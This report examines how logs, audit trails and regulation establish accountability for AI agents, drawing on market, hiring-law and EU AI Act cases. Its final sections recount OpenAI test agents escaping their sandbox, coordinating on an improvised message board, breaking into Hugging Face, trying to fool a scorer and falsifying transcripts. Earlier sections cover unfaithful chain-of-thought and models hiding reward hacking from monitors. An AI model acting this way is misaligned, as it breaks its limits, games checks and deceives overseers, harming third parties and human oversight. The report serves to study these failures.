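The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has at least two relevant drafts. Surapani and colleagues describe one on agent authentication and authorisation, which stresses that information about the user must be preserved through each hand-over so that auditors can use it. Du and Chen cite another, from 2026, on audit trails for agents. IETF drafts are proposals, and many never become standards.

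OpenTelemetry's draft conventions make it easier to combine logs, but a common format doesn't protect entries from tampering. Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. According to Surapani and colleagues, its cybersecurity centre has identified audit trail integrity as a gap and called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. For now, the retailer, the vendor and the bank would have to agree in their contracts on which identifiers to pass along, who signs what and how long to keep the records. That is feasible for three companies that already do business together, but not for agents that meet for the first time on the open internet.

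### Whether an agent's reasoning explains its action

The checking agent's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, would be valuable evidence if it showed why the agent let the refund through. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets several conditions for relying on such text, including that the written steps must influence the conclusion and leave out nothing critical to it. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

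A common test gives a model the same question with and without a hint. In a version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then add that a Stanford professor thinks a different answer is correct. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

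In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclosed their use of six kinds of hint. The disclosure rate was often below 20%. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts, training that rewarded correct outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward also failed to mention it. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

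*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching the text for a mention can mislead. A model might also mention the professor without being influenced by him. The paper's objection to treating every omission as a false explanation is fair, but it doesn't help an investigator much. Suppose the words "head office has approved this" in the customer's message persuaded the checking agent to clear the refund. If the agent's reasoning discusses only the customer's good payment history, the investigator will look in the wrong place even if every sentence is true.

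Hints are also artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models sometimes answered "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer. In its own experiments, the reasoning sometimes omitted an important part of the decision, and sometimes nobody could have predicted the action from it.

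*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, though far from perfect. If an agent has to apply a refund policy with twelve conditions, its notes probably played a part in the result. An agent can misread "900.0" as 9,000 without any visible reasoning, so anything it wrote about that step is weaker evidence.

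More capable models have not solved the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reported that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, in this case by reading the model's reasoning. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

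The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it routinely hides its reasons. OpenAI found no evidence of messages concealed in ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But a company that has to defend its agent's conduct can no longer assume that newer models will leave better explanations, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

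The trend could go further. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a more efficient architecture. They worried more about other companies extending the technique until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning at all than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

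Written reasoning is more useful to an investigator when it is incriminating than when it is innocent. The retailer has a good lead if the checking agent wrote that the refund broke the rules and then allowed it, but the vendor proves very little by showing that the agent wrote that everything was in order. Signing and hashing the reasoning would not change this, because they only establish that the agent produced those words.

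An experiment is a better way to check a stated reason. The vendor could re-run the checking agent with and without the words "head office has approved this". If the agent objects only when the words are missing, they probably affected its decision, regardless of the reason it gave.

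## Whether anyone acts on the record in markets, hiring and AI law

Even if the logs of the 9,000-euro refund were genuine and complete, and showed which company was at fault, some forum would still have to read them and hold that company to account. Nobody has much experience of this with AI agents, but US financial regulators have been investigating automated trading programs for years, and New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software since 2023. The EU's AI Act also requires logging, though most of those requirements have not yet taken effect.

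### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, so staff from both investigated. They published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and a final report on 30 September, nearly five months after it (CFTC, 2010, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

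Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), quote the regulators' account at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers.
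3. As other buyers withdrew, the high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures: in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

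The third step matters because the selling program based its sales on trading volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a 9% target means selling 9,000 in the next, even if many of those trades passed the same contracts back and forth. Both kinds of program could work as their owners designed them and still push prices down together.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the same market using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with identifiers for the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. They estimated how these traders' holdings normally moved with prices from second to second, and found no significant change in that relationship as prices fell. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

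The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The regulators focused on a huge sale and the frantic trading that followed it, while Kirilenko and colleagues stressed that the fastest traders behaved as they always did. The regulators had relied partly on the first version of the economists' paper. The paper's emphasis also changed between versions. In the 2014 revision of their draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) wrote that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In the published abstract, they wrote only that these traders' trading pattern did not change.

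These statements are compatible, because traders who always sell quickly will also sell quickly in a crash. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell further. Whether they did anything wrong depends on whether they should have kept buying, and Kirilenko and colleagues point out that nobody trading the E-mini had a formal obligation to do so. If the exchange had imposed one, the same trades might have been a breach.

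The reconstruction did lead to action. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC SEC Report Regarding the Events* (2010) called for an end to "stub quotes", offers to trade at absurd prices such as a penny, and for uniform rules on cancelling obviously mistaken trades. The SEC approved a ban on stub quotes that November. Regulators could make such changes without blaming anyone, and they never charged the mutual fund company. The five-second pause was a control that worked during the crash, before any reconstruction. CME Group, which runs the exchange, credited it with letting buyers return.

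### Five years to charge Navinder Sarao

The 2010 report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. US authorities unsealed charges against him on 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash. They accused him of *spoofing*, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. A large sell order suggests that prices are about to fall. If other traders lower their prices in response, the spoofer can buy at the lower price and cancel the sell order before anyone accepts it.

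The delay had several causes, and a shortage of raw data was probably not the main one. According to the criminal complaint, the exchange had already questioned Sarao's orders, and on the day of the crash it reminded him in writing that orders must be made in good faith. Congress did not ban spoofing by name until July 2010. Lawyers for an anonymous whistleblower said in 2015 that their client had found the pattern in market data and told the CFTC about it.

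The case also shows that misconduct can go undetected when a log omits certain kinds of events. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of trades but not of messages, so they could not observe orders that nobody accepted. A spoofer's false orders are meant never to become trades, so someone could have examined every trade record from 6 May without seeing one. In the refund case, the equivalent would be an agent that sends the bank a stream of payment orders and withdraws each one within a second.

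Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in custody and a year of home confinement. The plea did not establish how much he had contributed to the crash, and researchers still disagree about it. A forum can punish misconduct found in a record without resolving who caused the larger event.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

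US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues. Gensler (2023) recalled in *Statement On CAT Funding* that regulators had no readily available, consolidated data on orders when the flash crash happened. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule that led to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the consolidated audit trail works. Exchanges and brokers report when they receive, route, change, cancel or carry out an order for shares or listed options. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and a central system links these identifiers in a "daisy chain" and assigns one number to the order's whole history. If a customer's broker passes an order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange, an investigator can follow it through all three.

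Advocates of agent logs want something close to this for the refund. The retailer, the vendor and the bank would each have to report their own steps, and a neutral operator would join them into one history of request R-208. Unlike an older system based on completed trades, the CAT also records cancellations, so it is useful for investigating spoofing. But it does not cover futures, so it would not have contained Sarao's orders or the E-mini orders that started the flash crash.

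The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. On 15 July 2024, more than fourteen years after the crash, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, told the SEC that the system was fully in place.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the CAT's 2025 budget was over $248 million. Trading had grown much faster than the planners assumed, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget comes to less than $2 per million events, so a log can cost little per entry and still be expensive enough overall that people fight over who pays.

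In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), as Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* describes. The SEC approved a replacement on 16 March 2026, and opponents challenged it eight days later. A separate lawsuit disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the CAT at all.

The SEC has cut the system back in response to complaints about privacy and cost:

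| Date | Change | Effect on an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The SEC exempts the exchanges and FINRA from collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers | It is harder to identify a customer directly |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of US individuals become exempt too | An investigator has to ask a broker for the name |
| January 2026 | The SEC makes these exemptions permanent and allows the deletion of personal data already collected | The same applies to older records, companies and foreign customers |
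| March 2026 | The operators may delete data older than three years | Slow investigations may lose their evidence |

The first three changes reduced accountability less than one might expect, because the CAT still assigns each customer a code. Regulators can use the code to follow a person's trading across several brokers without knowing who it is, and they can get the name from a broker if the pattern looks suspicious. Chan and colleagues recommend similar tiered access for agent logs.

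The limit on retention, summarised in RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), seems more serious. Investigators can keep the records they need once they suspect somebody, but if misconduct stays hidden for four years, the CAT may no longer hold any record of it. The SEC expected the March changes to save between $50 million and $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, but it did not estimate how many cases regulators might lose. The 2026 budget was about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

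In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether it needed the CAT at all, and in November it decided to keep the system. Under a proposal that SEC (2026) announced on 20 November, which is not yet law, the agency would take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same information. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that the proposed rule would limit use of the data to authorised regulatory staff.

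Regulators use the data. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC cited it when prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which someone trades ahead of another investor's large order. Gensler said the SEC also used it in its report on the GameStop trading frenzy of 2021 and in analysing insider trading. These examples do not show how many cases would have failed without the data, which one would need to know to judge whether it is worth the money.

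### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on employers to publish audit results instead of using a central database. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

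The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a retailer's screening software shortlists 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 24/40, or 0.6. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* explains that auditors flag anything below 0.8 as possible adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a retailer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied. Publishing it also gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue the retailer under other discrimination laws, so the retailer has a reason to hope that Local Law 144 does not apply.

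In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study with Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

Nobody can tell whether the more than 95% of employers that posted nothing broke the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. An employer may have posted nothing because it does not use such software, because its software falls outside the legal definition, or because it is ignoring the law. Employers have a lot of discretion over which of these applies. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other considerations. A retailer that gives the software's score 30% of the weight, and an interview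 and references 35% each, does not have to publish anything, and applicants cannot see those weights.

Location adds another uncertainty. In its guidance for auditors, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says that fully remote jobs need a "fact specific analysis" if the employer has offices both inside and outside the city. A researcher usually cannot do that analysis from a job advert.

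A missing notice is therefore as ambiguous as the missing entry from the vendor's checking agent. The city could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, which one. A false statement would then be a provable violation.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city relied mainly on complaints and did little checking of its own. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce a duty to notify people, because an applicant who never receives a notice may not know there is anything to complain about. Consumer Reports' *New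 Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use even the documents that companies publish.

AI Audits USA reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations. They are only possible violations because the auditors faced the same difficulty over scope as the students. Still, if the figures are right, a gap that large suggests that the city could have found far more by looking harder at information it already had.

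The city has promised stronger enforcement. DCI Consulting has a financial interest in this because it sells bias audits, and AI Audits USA credits it with about a fifth of the published reports. But DLA Piper also describes enforcement as weak, and law firms like it advise the employers who would face the penalties.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power than New York's law does and relies less on the public. Its logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and safety components of certain products. Four of the Act's provisions matter most for agent logs.

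| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
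| Article 73 | The provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | Normally within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Article 12 describes the purposes of the log more than its contents. The log must help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match. Under a loose reading, the provider of a hiring agent could comply with a log that has no field for human approval. Technical standards may specify the details, but they were not ready in time, which was a major reason for postponing the duties.

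A regulator can demand a provider's logs by making a reasoned request under Article 21 of the EU AI Act. Regulators can fine companies up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching many of the Act's duties. A rejected job applicant has no general right under the Act to read the log. She can use Article 86 to ask the employer to explain the AI system's role in the decision, but she has to take the explanation largely on trust unless a regulator or court checks it.

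Six months is a short time for detecting some of these problems. If a screening agent slightly disadvantages older applicants, it may take several rounds of hiring before anyone could notice, and by then the retailer may have lawfully deleted the first round's logs. Six months is only the minimum, since the Act calls for a period suited to the system's purpose and other laws may require longer, but many companies will probably keep logs no longer than that.

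### When the duties begin

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but different parts of it begin to apply at different times. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force six days before that deadline, on 27 July. Technical papers on agent logging sometimes wrongly describe these duties as already in force.

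The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. Systems on the market before the duties start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 73 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, and the postponement does not directly cover that chapter. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed, so in practice Article 73 seems to be delayed too. Since August 2025, however, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. That duty applies to the company behind the model, which might not be any of the three companies in the refund case.

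### Agents from several providers

None of the three refund agents looks high-risk, because correcting refunds is not one of the uses the Act lists, so the Act would probably not require any of them to keep a log, even after 2027. Losing 8,100 euros through a payment error is also much less severe than the death, serious damage or breach of fundamental rights that makes an incident "serious".

Hiring is a better test. Suppose the retailer uses agents from three different companies to screen applications, book interviews and send messages. The screening agent is classified as high-risk, but the booking agent may not be if it performs only a narrow procedural task. If a suitable applicant never gets an interview, the screening log may show that she passed, but the booking agent's operator may have kept no records.

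Even if all three agents were high-risk, each company would have to keep only the logs under its own control. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require the companies to share an identifier for the applicant or combine their records. Article 25 partly helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. This works less well for an independent agent that the system interacts with while operating than for a supplier whose component is inside the system.

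Reporting could go wrong in the same way. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If three providers' agents were involved, each provider might think another's agent was the more likely cause. The 15-day limit puts pressure on them, but a company that has seen only its own part of the evidence may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report. The Act also forbids a provider, before it informs the authorities, from altering its system in ways that could affect a later investigation. An investigator would want that rule to cover all three agents.

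If the retailer uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applications, it can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with heavier duties than it may expect. This is probably the Act's most useful provision for the problem of many hands, because it gives the regulator one company to start with.

Until these duties begin, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish. Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Almost all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a failure could involve a model developer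 as well as the companies that built and deployed the agent.

The Index measures public disclosure, so a low score does not mean that a developer keeps poor logs. A company might record every tool call and publish none of those records. But a retailer choosing a vendor, or a journalist investigating an accident, often has only the public information to rely on.

### Who reads the record, and what follows

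| Record | Who holds it | Who may read it | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini trading data, 2010 | The exchange, which supplied it to the CFTC | The CFTC and economists it authorised | A public reconstruction within five months; charges against Sarao after nearly five years |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | A central operator that FINRA oversees | Staff of the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges | Some enforcement cases and continuing disputes over cost and privacy |
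| Local Law 144 audits | Each employer | Anyone, if the employer publishes | Few documents and little enforcement |
| EU AI Act logs | Each provider and deployer | Regulators, on request | Nothing yet for most high-risk systems |

The three systems probably differ most in whether someone receives the record before anyone suspects a problem. Brokers report to the CAT whether or not they have done anything wrong, so regulators can search it for misconduct that nobody has noticed. A European regulator will have to know which company to ask. In New York, the employer first decides whether it has anything to disclose. Automatic reporting is also the most expensive and intrusive of the three, and the SEC's retreat on personal data suggests political limits on how far any government could extend it to agents that handle people's shopping, email and job applications.

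A cheaper design would require automatic reporting only for certain events, such as payments above a threshold or an agent overriding a check. The refund of 9,000 euros would then have produced a report the same day. Some office would still need enough staff to read the reports, as the case of the 32 companies in New York suggests.

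## What the records settled after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. They left an unusually detailed record, including their messages to one another and their written reasoning, and outside investigators got to read most of it. The record shows fairly clearly what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI kept testing after its staff had noticed warning signs, which is probably the more important question for the lawsuits that followed.

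### The attack

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, which became their message board.

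Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their logs and reject any string they had not obtained by doing the task. In fact, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some hoped that Hugging Face's files would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The agents broke in the next day, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By then they had run their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking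 tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Who did what

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

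The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them, identified a likely author for six more, and found no author for the remaining one. Identifying a message's author is easier than failure attribution because it doesn't require working out what would have happened without the message.

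The investigators could also trace the roles of particular agents. One that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board by asking for help with an impossible task. Ten hours later, it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer organised hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents led the attack itself. JAN183411, for example, was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then assigned other agents to different parts of the break-in.

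This much detail about roles matters less for assigning blame here than it would with a human gang, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model and OpenAI had launched all of them. PHASEONE10841 may not have been necessary, since other agents had started a different message board five hours earlier. The roles help engineers understand how the agents organised themselves, but OpenAI has to answer for the agents' actions regardless of which agent led.

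The agents' motives are less certain. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were after solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident their tasks had no proper solution. METR's account seems more convincing because it draws on the agents' reasoning at the time, which Hugging Face could not see. However, the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive.

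Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The investigators also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human. They found between three and six that had briefly considered it, and none that had done it.

### Whose agents they were

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. Its investigators eventually recovered a record of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK. Such a record can show in great detail what an intruder did without showing who the intruder was working for, especially when the intruder uses other people's credentials and servers.

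OpenAI's report explains how the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were still breaking through security controls. Staff traced some of this activity to an account on an outside storage service, where agents had been stashing files.

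On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

Comparing the two companies' records linked the attack to OpenAI a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. This was partly luck, because OpenAI was investigating a different problem and the agents had left the credentials where its staff could find them. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose might have revealed the link sooner, but agents using stolen credentials were unlikely to identify themselves. OpenAI would have had to attach identifiers to all outgoing traffic, and these agents had already found ways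 around its network controls.

### Gaps and falsified entries

The records also had weaknesses that would matter in court. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credential for the package store, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. But on the message board that agents set up two days later, any agent could post under any name.

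On 13 July, an agent admitted that it accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, a practice similar to what security engineers recommend for agent logs. METR counted at least 19 agents that published signing keys, and 429 signed messages, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators became confident that each name on the board belonged to a single agent only after they matched messages to a much fuller set of transcripts.

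Agents also communicated in places nobody had intended for that purpose. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the package store. Agents exchanged other material outside the store, for example through Hugging Face datasets, although METR thinks this was a small minority of the total.

METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts end too early, and others have gaps because the agent's virtual computer was reset. The transcripts also lack times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent checked the time. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions so that the investigators could test this method.

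OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the package store to edit or delete messages, so the copy may not match what they originally posted. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and it considers major changes unlikely.

The most serious problem is that some agents falsified their transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that misrepresent what the agent did. These calls were meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators, and every case METR found was a small and fairly obvious test. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect. METR thinks that if agents had managed anything much more ambitious, it would have found some intermediate attempts too. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

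OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet the investigators found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true only if the monitors use a different log, so anyone who relies on those monitors should want to know which log they use. Signing or hashing the log would not have prevented this falsification, because the agents changed the information before the system recorded it.

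### Reading the record with one of the models involved

The investigators had six days on site. There were 1,300 transcripts, and many were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges that the analysis was unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such errors, and they expect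 that they missed others.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary, if anything, made the conduct sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

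METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another developer could check the analysis by repeating it, although that model might make similar mistakes. The main findings do not depend entirely on Sol's judgement, since the investigators read many of the messages themselves and OpenAI repeated part of the work on tracing authors. The evidence is weaker for the report's descriptions of what agents intended and how impressive their coordination was.

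### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of similar behaviour weeks before anyone attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes several occasions on which its staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | It reports no immediate action |
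| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package store | It took the store offline, replaced it and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in its research systems | It stopped the ExploitGym runs |

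The board that staff saw in May and June was an earlier one, which disappeared when OpenAI replaced the package store. The agents soon built another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at the time of the first board or of the significance of the messages between agents. It now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

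Responders had correctly identified the test and the message board two weeks before the break-in, so the failure was not in logging. OpenAI lacked a way to get that information to someone who understood its importance and had the authority to stop the tests. The on-call staff may have had a sensible reason for their advice, such as believing that the activity was confined to a sandbox. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge this without knowing what the staff knew and what their instructions were.

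Letting the behaviour continue may also have made it worse. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents could access the earlier board and, through it, information about reaching the internet. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone, and that improvised communication between agents had become more serious as training went on. If someone had acted on the May evidence, the model might have been less inclined to behave this way in July.

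### The terms of the outside inquiry

The METR and Redwood inquiry could not examine these decisions. On 29 July, the investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together and whether ExploitGym contributed. In an earlier post, METR had proposed questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned improvements.

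The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also had no access to the research model that had led the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so.

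The investigators' findings depended heavily on the data OpenAI chose to share. They first planned to spend two days on site, and by the end of that visit they had about 285 transcripts. When they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, they could identify the senders of only three. OpenAI later identified six with a more detailed search. The investigators received the fuller set only on their third visit, in mid-August, and only then learned that agents had falsified tool calls. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have missed this finding, one of its most important.

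METR defends the arrangement mainly by arguing that companies do not have to let outsiders in, and that if an investigation is too hostile, the next company may not invite anyone. The investigators admit that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also found OpenAI's staff very forthcoming, and they see value in involving independent researchers while a company is still investigating.

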